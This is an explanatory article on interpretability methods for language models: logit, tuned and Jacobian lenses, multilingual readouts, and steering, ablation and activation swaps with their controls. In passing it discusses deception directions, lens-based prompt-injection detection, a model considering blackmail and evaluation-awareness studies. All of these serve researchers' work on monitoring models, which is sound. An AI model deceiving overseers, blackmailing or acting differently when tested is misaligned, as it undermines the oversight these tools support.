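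The sign of a cosine depends partly on labelling. If we subtract the averages in the opposite order, honesty minus deception becomes deception minus honesty, and its cosine with every other direction changes sign. A negative cosine therefore supports only the claim that two contrasts run in opposite directions as labelled. We also can't tell from the cosine which side of each contrast is responsible. Suppose deception minus honesty has a cosine of −0.6 with compliance minus refusal. Deceptive texts may resemble refusals, perhaps because both are evasive, or honest texts may resemble compliance because both are informative. These explanations have very different implications for an overseer. Comparing the four averages with a common neutral baseline might distinguish them.

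## Reading intermediate activations as words

Researchers build a concept direction from texts they choose, and that choice can change every cosine. A language model's unembedding already contains labelled word vectors, so researchers don't have to build them. Comparing an activation from the middle of the network with all of these vectors gives a ranked list of words, which is much easier to read than a table of cosines. Three methods known as lenses make this comparison differently, and they often rank different words highest for the same activation.

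### The logit lens

The simplest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes the activation h(ℓ) from layer ℓ, applies the model's final normalisation, and computes a dot product with each token's unembedding u(t):

score of token t = u(t) · norm(h(ℓ))

This gives the prediction that the model would make if all the layers after ℓ added nothing.

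When nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the first few layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave plausible guesses, and by the middle of the network the model's eventual choice was usually near the top of the list. After the words "model with 175", for example, the top word was at first "million" and later a comma. (The actual text continued with "billion".)

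The logit lens assumes that early and late layers use the same coordinates for the same words, but the transformer architecture doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the unembedding is (0,1) for "spider" and (1,0) for "the". An early layer might represent a spider as (1,0), and later layers might rotate this to (0,1). The model would correctly output "spider", but the logit lens would give "the" at the early layer. The original post suggests two reasons why such rotations are mostly absent from GPT-2. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so it is easiest to leave information where it is. Weight decay also favours many small changes over a few large ones.

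Even when the coordinates agree, a reading can miss information that the model has stored. In one test, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from an earlier sentence, but at the position where it made the prediction, the word ranked low in the reading until the last few layers. The word stayed unusually high in the ranking at the position of the first "plasma", so the model may have kept the information there and retrieved it late.

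*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens works much less well on several other models. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word in more than half of the layers was often just the word the model had just read. The lens also favours certain words whatever the input, so a word may rank high at a middle layer for that reason alone. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over words at most layers differed from the final one by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times as large as the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

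### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction, the tuned lens. Before applying the logit lens, it multiplies the activation by a matrix A and adds a vector b, both learned separately for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b until the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. A can undo a rotation, and b can stand in for the average contribution of the skipped layers. The resulting predictions are much closer to the final output than those of the logit lens.

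Because of that training target, the lens can learn the later layers' computation instead of showing what an activation contains now. Suppose a question asks for a country's capital, and one coordinate, x, is 1 when the country is France and −1 when it is Italy. Later layers keep x and compute a second coordinate, y, which is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. The early layer has only x, but x predicts y perfectly, so when the question is about France, a lens trained on the final output will rank "Paris" first before the model has worked out the capital.

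Gurnee and colleagues observed this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question whose answer was "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step was "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards (layers are numbered from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth). In the first third of the model, nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input. A fixed list of common words can improve a prediction without containing any information about the activation.

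The tuned lens is still a good choice for predicting the model's output, and its predictions can be useful in themselves. Belrose and colleagues used changes in these predictions from layer to layer to detect prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model processes), often with near-perfect accuracy.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, relies on the effects of small changes. If we slightly change one number in an activation at layer ℓ and position t, the final activations at that position and later ones shift a little. The Jacobian is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of a final activation changes as we change the j-th number of the intermediate one.

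Gurnee and colleagues computed this matrix for a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, which they sampled to resemble pretraining data. They averaged it over the texts, over every position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then proceed as in the logit lens:

score of token t = u(t) · norm(J(ℓ)h(ℓ))

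If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. In the rotation example, J(ℓ) would be the rotation, and the lens would correctly give "spider". Apart from the normalisation, the score equals the dot product of the original activation with J(ℓ)ᵀu(t). The Jacobian lens therefore measures similarity between an activation and a set of word vectors, after translating the word vectors into the layer's coordinates.

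Averaging over prompts separates a concept from how a particular prompt uses it. Suppose that strengthening a spider direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every prompt. It also raises "eight" by 2 in a prompt about legs, "web" by 2 in a prompt about homes, and "fear" by 2 in a prompt about phobias. From the first prompt alone, we would label the direction "eight". Averaged over all three, "spider" rises by 1 and the other words by 0.67 each, so we would label it "spider".

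Using rates of change can also stop the lens from skipping ahead. In the example of France and Paris, suppose later layers compute y with a steep switch that is flat near x = 1 and x = −1. A small change to x then leaves y as it was, while x passes through the residual stream unchanged, so the Jacobian lens would give "France". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, explains the difference between the two lenses in much the same way.

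However, the explanation depends on how the activations are distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that if activations follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals the least-squares regression slope. If x were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, both slopes from x to y would be about 0.8, and the Jacobian lens would skip ahead just as much as a regression. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real activations are far from normal because a few values are enormous. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a Jacobian lens and a regression lens to English text for the same model, and the two lenses' top words differed on 49 to 92 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer.

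### Where the readouts make sense

In Sonnet 4.5, readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the top words often name something relevant that doesn't appear in the prompt and isn't the next word of the answer. In the last few layers, the top words become predictions of the next token. When Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top of the readout was first 21, then 42 about eight layers later, and finally the answer, 49.

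Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to find it. One of their experiments suggests that the model itself changes at about layer 38. They gave the model blends of two country names in varying proportions and measured, without the lens, which country each activation was closer to. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

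Yan and colleagues' results suggest instead that the lens's early-layer readouts may be blank because the lens is inaccurate there. In Qwen3-8B, an open model, they estimated how far the average Jacobian departs from the true effect of the later layers, and found that the error was largest in early layers. Blank readouts from those layers therefore can't establish that there was nothing to read. Both explanations could be partly right, since early layers may contain little to read and the lens may also miss some of it.

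### Comparing the three lenses

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of problems, each requiring a known intermediate word that was in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The problems included two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. A lens was counted as recovering the intermediate word if it ranked the word among its top k at any layer, and the researchers combined the results for many values of k into one score. They also measured how well each lens matched the model's next-token prediction.

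| Task | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering unspoken intermediates | second | worst | best |
| Matching the model's next-token prediction | second through most layers | best | worst through most layers |

The Jacobian lens recovered more intermediates in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and word associations, and substantial for the other four sets. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing in the sets on associations and rhymes, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also found that intervening on the Jacobian lens's word vectors had larger effects on the output.

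The opposite rankings make sense if the lenses measure different things. Barez and colleagues describe the logit and tuned lenses as estimates of which token is likely to come next, and the Jacobian lens as a measure of how an activation influences outputs. In their example, a model that reads the name "Michael Jordan" retrieves facts such as "basketball" because they may be useful later, even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The Jacobian lens's measured advantage seems to come mostly from including effects on later tokens, since versions restricted to the current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

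The reviewer and two collaborators also built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 texts. They reproduced the results for problems in other languages and for misspelled words, but not those for rhymes or arithmetic. The reviewer suggests that the model's weaker abilities or mistakes in the replication could explain the failures. The main comparison therefore has some independent support, but a lens that works on one kind of problem in one model may not work on other problems or models.

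Gurnee and colleagues also describe several limits of the method. It has one vector per token, so it can't directly name a concept that takes several tokens. Readouts from a model considering blackmail included the fragments "black" and "ext", and those from a model that needed the word "photosynthesis" included "phot". They experimented with a version that covers about 12,700 common words, which gave both words in full, though they say it shares some faults with the tuned lens. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader. The words also come without grammar, so an overseer couldn't tell from a list containing "user", "assistant" and "lie" who was lying to whom.

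What a lens can show depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". The reviewer's team found such tokens in Jacobian-lens readouts for ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and gibberish. The team suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent something similar, but a lens for those models has no single token for it.

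### Losing to the logit lens on GPT-2

An independent test on GPT-2 seems to contradict Gurnee and colleagues' results. The test used 60 new prompts to compare how high the logit lens and the Jacobian lens ranked the token that the model chose next. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium (355 million). At the remaining layer the two were practically tied, with median ranks of 220 and 221. In the small model's early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the chosen token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43 throughout.

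The scoring task explains much of this. In Sonnet 4.5, too, the Jacobian lens was the worst at predicting the next token, though it was the best at recovering intermediates. Ranking "spider" first just before the model outputs "eight" would lower a lens's score in the GPT-2 test and raise it in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison.

The GPT-2 test also scored the lenses on tokens one to five places further ahead. On the small model, the Jacobian lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, even though it includes effects on later tokens. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and 8 nats correspond to a factor of about 3,000 in probability.) On the medium model the gap was smaller, rising from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to 7.3 for the furthest. This is a weakness for forecasting text, but less of a problem for finding concepts, because a word that an activation could lead a model to say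 doesn't have to be among the next few words.

Model size is a less convincing explanation, although nobody has ruled it out. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, compares the lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model with 34 layers. After "the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens produced "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens produced "spider" only after layer 26. This result comes from a single prompt, and the model is eleven times the size of GPT-2 medium. But it is good evidence that the Jacobian lens can find intermediates earlier than the logit lens in a model smaller than Claude.

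GPT-2 may also be an unusual model to test. The logit lens already works well on it, which leaves less to correct. Its average Jacobian was very sensitive to the first few tokens of each text. Leaving out the first 16 positions reduced the typical rank of the right token in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 reduced it to 408. In Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first few tokens made no meaningful difference. A few extreme values probably distorted GPT-2's average. The cause probably wasn't too little data, since increasing the number of texts from 30 to 150 barely changed the result, and ten were enough to beat the other lenses in Sonnet 4.5.

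The scoring task can explain why the Jacobian lens lost, but perhaps not why it lost so badly. A better test would give GPT-2 problems with known intermediate results, but GPT-2 would have to be able to solve them, because otherwise there might be no intermediate result to find.

### Do multilingual models think in English?

Researchers have used lenses to argue that multilingual models do some of their thinking in English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) examines the question with the logit lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), it answered 大 ("big"), but Jacobian lens readouts from intermediate layers also contained the English words "big" and "bigger", along with "Chinese". They suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and then translates.

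He and colleagues tested whether the language of a readout comes from the model or from the lens. They built Jacobian lenses for two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, using 100 texts in one language for each lens. Then they applied lenses from different languages to the same activations. In one example, they asked Qwen in Chinese about the capital of the United Kingdom. For the same activation at layer 26, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦, the Chinese word for London.

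The table shows how often two lenses put different words at the top. Each range covers four layers.

| Lenses compared | Model | Prompts with different top words |
|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | Ministral | 64 to 100% |
| Two English or two Chinese, from separate texts | Ministral | 1 to 10% |
| English and Chinese | Qwen | 51 to 80% |
| English and German | Qwen | 29 to 80% |

On 39 of 80 prompts, the English lens for Qwen mostly produced words in the Latin alphabet and the Chinese lens mostly produced Chinese characters. This split was less common when each lens was fitted on 300 texts, so too little text may explain part of it. But the lenses' top words still differed about as often overall.

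The way the lens works probably explains this. In English text, an activation that represents London makes the word "London" more likely, and in Chinese text it makes 伦敦 more likely. Averaging over English text keeps the first effect and largely misses the second. If the texts used to build Gurnee and colleagues' lens were mostly English, as pretraining data often is, its readouts would favor English words.

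He and colleagues also found that the two lenses agree more than their top words suggest. They used a sparse autoencoder to break each token's unembedding into features shared with other tokens, to see which features produced a score. When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top words, the same feature contributed most to both scores in 44 per cent of cases for Qwen and about 60 per cent for Ministral. In the London example, one feature dominated the scores of both "London" and 伦敦. The activation seems to represent the city in a form that either word can express, with the lens largely determining the language of the top word.

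This doesn't settle the matter for the logit lens, which isn't fitted on any texts. But the logit lens can favour English for another reason, which the review raises as a possible problem for readouts in general. Its scores are dot products, so they depend on the length of a word's vector as well as its direction. Suppose the first coordinate represents size and the second represents language, and the unembeddings are (3,1.5) for "big" and (2,−1) for 大. An activation of (1,0) contains no information about language, and its cosine with both words is 0.89. But the scores are 3 and 2, so "big" ranks first. English words might well have longer vectors if they are more common in training, though the reviewer offers this only as a possibility and still thinks Claude represents things in English by default.

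Readouts also differ between models. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the start of reasoning in three models, Qwen-3, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. English tokens became dominant at an earlier layer in Qwen-3 than in the other two. In the last few layers, Swallow's readouts shifted to English and CAT-Thinking's to other languages. The paper calls the logit lens suggestive rather than causal evidence. Even if its readouts reflect the language of a computation, that language isn't always English.

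Gurnee and colleagues also have causal evidence: when they swapped the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model's Chinese answer changed to "long". But if "big" and 大 share most of their features, changing one will also affect the other, so a representation shared between languages would explain the result equally well. Showing that the computation is in English would require further evidence, such as English words still ranking highest when the lens is computed from Chinese text and the word vectors all have the same length.

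### What a word at the top of the list establishes

Some word always ranks first, because even a random vector has a larger dot product with one token than with all the others. Before interpreting a top-ranked word, a researcher should check that it doesn't rank equally high for unrelated prompts. If it passes, the Jacobian lens supports the fairly modest claim that the activation favours this word over others, according to a linear estimate averaged over certain texts. We can call this a disposition towards a word, which is different from a disposition to behave in a certain way. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes the readout as content that the model could make available for later verbalisation, but the model may never say the word.

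The word's meaning can also be unclear, because a token has a single unembedding for all its senses. "Bug" gets the same label whether the text is about insects or software. Using eight of the features behind the score for each sense, He et al. identified the correct sense about 90 per cent of the time for 20 ambiguous words in Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 41 per cent when they shuffled the training labels. So the activation may well contain a distinction that the list of words omits.

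### What a missing word does not show

A word can be missing from the readout even though the model is using the information. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of a certain length and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. When they asked how long the lines were, number words appeared at twenty positions in the same kind of passage. The model evidently represented the length both times, but in a form that the lens could detect only when the task called for a number in words or digits.

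The averaging can also remove a concept that has large effects. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the strength of the lens's response to a direction is the product of the average size of the direction's effect on later activations, the consistency of that effect across token positions, and its consistency across contexts. Suppose a direction raises the score of "yes" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. The average is zero, so the direction doesn't contribute to the readout for "yes", even though it changes the score in every context. The effects of a representation that the user is lying might average out in this way if it led the model to object in some conversations and play along in others. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction the lens selects can account for an arbitrarily small share of the variance in the activations. This fits Gurnee and colleagues'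 finding that the words active at one time never accounted for more than 10 per cent.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to treat missing words as evidence. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model accept false statements. Words related to falsity were rare in the Jacobian-lens readouts, and the paper interprets their rarity as a sign that the model treats the statement as true. This check is reasonable because the model's answers alone can't show whether it believes the statement or is just going along with it. But the result is informative only if the same words appear, in the same model and at the same layers, when it processes a statement that it treats as false.

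The result also depends on which words the researcher looks for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used Jacobian-lens readouts to predict whether a model would produce a marker connected with recognising a test. With a word list taken from Anthropic's work, the median AUROC across four benchmarks was 0.531, barely better than guessing. With a longer list, it was 0.717 for the same lens and token position. Someone who had tried only the first list might have concluded that the activations contained almost no sign of the marker.

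## Interventions: does the model use what the similarity suggests?

A list of top-ranked words can omit information that a model uses and include information that it doesn't. Researchers can test use more directly by changing an activation during a run, but they make the change with the same kinds of vectors whose similarity they are trying to interpret. If the vectors for two concepts are similar, changing the activation along one also partly changes it along the other.

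### Adding, removing and swapping directions

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a concept direction of length 1 and α sets the strength. If v stands for deception, steering should make the model behave more deceptively. If it does, the direction can produce the behaviour, though the model may normally produce it in some other way.

Ablation removes the direction v by replacing h with h − (h·v)v, which sets the component along v to 0. If the model uses that direction for the concept, it should then get worse at tasks that need the concept and stay about as good at the rest.

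A swap measures how much of two concepts an activation contains and exchanges the amounts. If the activation is three parts "spider", one part "ant" and a remainder unrelated to either, the swap makes it one part "spider" and three parts "ant" and leaves the remainder unchanged. The prediction is more specific here, because the new output has to be right for the new concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they swapped the Jacobian lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Damaging the model could easily have produced a wrong answer, but probably not 6, the number of legs on an ant.

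Swaps can also show that a model doesn't use a concept for a particular task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer about the language, and changed its example of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. A claim that a model uses a concept should therefore specify the task.

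### The country that makes champagne

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, discusses the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model might reach "Paris" by first working out that the country is France and then recalling its capital. If so, replacing the model's representation of France with that of China in the middle layers should change the answer to "Beijing".

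But the answer could also change if the model never performed the first step. Suppose four coordinates measure how French, how Chinese, how country-like and how capital-like an activation is.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| France | (1,0,1,0) |
| China | (0,1,1,0) |
| Paris | (1,0,0,1) |
| Beijing | (0,1,0,1) |

Suppose the model goes straight from champagne to Paris, so its activation is (1,0,0,1). Swapping France for China exchanges the first two coordinates and gives (0,1,0,1), which is Beijing. This is the result the two-step explanation predicts, even though this model never represented the country.

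Nanda describes this rival explanation as a general "Frenchness" that combines with a direction for capital cities. A simpler version assumes only that the vectors for France and Paris have a fairly high cosine similarity, so changing one approximates changing the other. The cosine can understate this problem. In the table, it is only 0.5 for France and Paris, but swapping France for China is the same edit as swapping Paris for Beijing, because the difference between the vectors is identical in both cases.

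Researchers can also test the rival explanation by comparing the two swaps at each layer. If the swaps are nearly the same edit, they should work about equally well as each other at any given layer. If the vectors are unrelated and the model takes two steps, the country swap should work at layers where the model has computed only the country, and the capital swap should start to work at later layers.

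### The evidence from Claude and from Qwen

Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. After the swap, the matching new answer ranked first in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also compared swapping the intermediate with swapping the answer over different ranges of layers in Sonnet. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier and was much more effective in the middle layers.

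This is good evidence against both versions of the rival explanation. If the France vector had worked only because it contained some of Paris, swapping Paris itself should have worked at least as well. However, the comparison includes only successful trials. If success meant that the intermediate swap had worked, this selection would favour that swap, although it wouldn't obviously make the swap work earlier.

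Nanda and two collaborators repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B with new prompts, measuring how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. Swapping the intermediate raised it slightly, so the experiment at first seemed to replicate. But they also tried swapping the answer, which "turned out to strictly dominate". Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related.

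The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and prompts were different. But a researcher who had tried only the intermediate swap on Qwen would have reported a successful causal test. The swap did change the output, but crediting that change to the country would have been a mistake, because it could have come from whatever the country's vector shared with the capital's. An intervention that changes several related concepts at once therefore leaves the similarity score ambiguous.

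Nanda's explanation came after the result, so it needs its own test. One could calculate the cosine between the directions of the intermediate swap and the answer swap for each prompt. If the explanation is right, the answer swap should lose its advantage where this cosine is low. Questions about how many legs an animal has might be good candidates, since there is no obvious reason for the difference between an ant and a spider to resemble the difference between 6 and 8.

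### Where the swap works

The position of an edit can also help distinguish an intermediate step from an answer. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Using the Jacobian lens, they could read "Texas" at "Dallas" from an early layer and at the last word, "is", from about layer 23 of 34.

Swapping Texas for California at "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Across 40 pairs of American cities, such swaps gave the new state's capital 92 per cent of the time, about as often as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other city. Swaps at the last word succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time, and on the Dallas question the model answered "California". If the vector for Texas had contained a large part of Austin, swapping it at the last word, next to the output, should have produced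 Sacramento. The similarity explanation therefore looks unlikely for these prompts. The results also suggest that a word can be readable at a position where the model doesn't use it to find the answer.

For cities outside the United States, the capital became readable at the last word no later than the country in 77 per cent of prompts, as we would expect if the model had memorised each city's capital. Yet swapping the country at the city's name still produced the new country's capital in 98 per cent of pairs. We therefore can't conclude from even a nearly perfect success rate that the model used the country as a separate step.

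Another useful test is to apply the same swap to several questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to fit China each time. A simple resemblance between France and Paris can't explain this, because the same edit produced several unrelated answers. A general "Chineseness" could explain it, but a direction that changes all these answers can reasonably be said to represent China. Swaps were less reliable across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Most failures involved concepts that had been only weakly present in the activation before the swap.

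### Unreliable steering and incomplete removal

An intervention that works in one model may fail in another. Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Function vectors add the average outputs of selected attention heads to an activation, and task vectors replace an activation with one from a prompt that contains worked examples. The third, DoLa, adjusts the model's predictions by comparing the last layer with an earlier one through the logit lens. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. For example, DoLa raised one score on a truthfulness test from 0.41 to 0.52 in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen 2 72B.

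Steering can also be unreliable within a model. Braun notes that a method that works on average often has little effect on individual outputs, or moves some of them the wrong way, so researchers should report how many outputs moved in each direction.

An intervention can fail even when the model uses the concept. When Zahedi and colleagues used lens vectors to swap words in antonym and translation tasks, the model gave the new word's answer at most 7 per cent of the time. Copying the new word's whole activation worked 80 to 88 per cent of the time, so the activation contained information that the model used but the lens vectors didn't capture. Words with many senses tended to have worse vectors, probably because the lens averages over contexts in which the word means different things.

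The same inaccuracy makes removal incomplete. Suppose the model represents a concept along (1,0), but the researcher estimates the direction as (0.8,0.6), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction. Removing the estimated direction from an activation of (5,0) gives (1.8,−2.4). This leaves 36 per cent of the concept in place and adds a new component. The model may then behave as before because it is using what remains, or behave differently because of the new component.

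Researchers can compensate by subtracting more than the activation contains along the estimated direction, but this also magnifies the error in the estimate. Nanda's team ran into this problem with the Qwen tokens for phrases like "what does it mean", which appear in readouts for ambiguous sentences. Removing them had little effect. Pushing activations away from them made the model worse at recognising puns and continuing rhymes, but Nanda cautions that such a push may simply be breaking the model, which is hard to rule out.

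The part of a representation that an intervention changes can still affect the model's answer more than its share of the variance suggests. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations to build directions for unstated intermediate steps, then split each direction into a part made of Jacobian lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they also held the lens part at its original value in every later layer, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent, so most of its effect had come from later layers rebuilding the lens part.

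### Activations the model would not produce

Editing an activation may produce one that no ordinary input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often do this. The difference from ordinary activations is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The paper offers a way to reduce such differences, but no general method for telling which ones are harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason, so there are no known cases to test such a method on.

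Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how an unused pathway can produce a convincing result. Their example is a network with three hidden units. An input x gives the hidden activation (x,0,x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

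Now suppose we run the network on 1 and replace the component of its activation along (1,1,0)/√2 with the corresponding component from its activation for 5. This changes the activation from (1,0,1) to (3,2,1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although the third unit still holds 1. The patch switches on the second unit because the first unit differs between the two inputs.

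They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. If a sentence describes Mary and John going to a shop, where John hands someone a drink, the model correctly names Mary as the recipient. They looked for where the model stores the order of the names using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

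| What they patched | One MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although patching the whole layer had a slight opposite effect. Removing the part of the direction that shouldn't have mattered also eliminated most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a pathway. The residual stream direction passed the same test, and they regard it as faithful to the model's computation.

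### The replies to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can reject a faithful direction. In the three-unit network, the faithful direction is (0,0,1). Removing the part that has no effect on the output leaves (0,0.4,0.2). Patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the remainder seems to keep only 20 per cent of the effect.

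That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the output depends only on the direction (0,2,1), and both remainders lie along it. The small network is therefore an example of how a patch can mislead, but we can't use it to check whether the test would detect a misleading patch. The MLP layer in GPT-2 doesn't have this problem, because its output has hundreds of dimensions.

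Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They see the effects as facts about the network's geometry, which arise because activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore. The small network has more than one valid description, and Makelov and colleagues agree that rotating its units would make the misleading direction the faithful one. In a real transformer, though, the rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

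The strength of the GPT-2 evidence is also disputed. The MLP direction changed which name the model chose in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently halves the model's preference is important even if it rarely reverses it. This seems reasonable, but small effects are easier to produce by accident, so the comparison with the whole layer becomes more important.

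In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) make that comparison the standard for every learned direction. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 example, the rest of the MLP layer would have had to do so by about 55 percentage points.

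Such excesses are common. On a set of movie reviews, a direction trained with DAS moved the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B about three times as far as replacing the model's entire last activation did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole activation, rather than to maximize its own effect, removed most of the excess. A direction that moves the output further therefore doesn't necessarily match the concept better.

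As they acknowledge, their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one. In the three-unit network, patching the misleading direction and patching the whole activation both change the output by 4, so the misleading direction would pass the check. They also measured patching, not steering or removal. Still, they raise the safety concern that an edit trained to suppress a behaviour might work through an unused route and leave the model's own route intact.

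### Controls that make a result count

The usual first control is an edit of the same size in a random direction. In Zahedi and colleagues' two-step experiments, random edits never produced the predicted capital, so general disruption can't explain the successful swaps. But this control is easy to pass, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions the model uses, while a direction for a related concept may not be.

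Directions for similar concepts are therefore a stricter control. For the champagne prompt, these would include the direction for Paris, which changed the interpretation of the Qwen result, and perhaps one for French culture in general. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used matched foil concepts as controls when it repeated some of Gurnee and colleagues' tests on models that run the same layers several times. In one test for concepts that a question should evoke, the targets scored no better than the foils.

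Researchers should also vary the strength of the edit. If a direction carries the concept, the predicted output should become more likely as the strength rises, over a range in which the model still works normally. If the effect appears only at a strength that also makes unrelated answers much worse, the edit is more likely to have damaged the model. Even a steady rise doesn't identify the concept, because strengthening the direction for France would also strengthen whatever it shares with the direction for Paris.

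Outputs that don't contain the concept's own word are the most informative. Steering towards "spider" may just make the model say "spider", whereas changing its answer from 8 to 6 requires the model to use the concept. Zahedi and colleagues found that different directions for the same word can produce these two effects. Adding a word's logit lens direction at the last position made the model say the word from about layer 7, while adding its Jacobian lens direction there worked only in layers near the end. The Jacobian lens direction was much better at changing the fact that the model reasoned from. The two directions had a cosine of about 0.3 or less in the middle layers.

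Experiments that remove vectors need a similar precaution. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word vectors at each position, they kept any whose word was among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that they wouldn't cause wrong answers simply by deleting the right ones. Performance still fell sharply on two-step questions but barely changed on simple classification.

The corresponding test for a deception direction is whether steering changes whether the model tells its user the truth, rather than how often it uses words like "lie". The comparison should include directions for fiction, evasiveness and discussion of other people's lies, because any of these could also make the model's statements less truthful.

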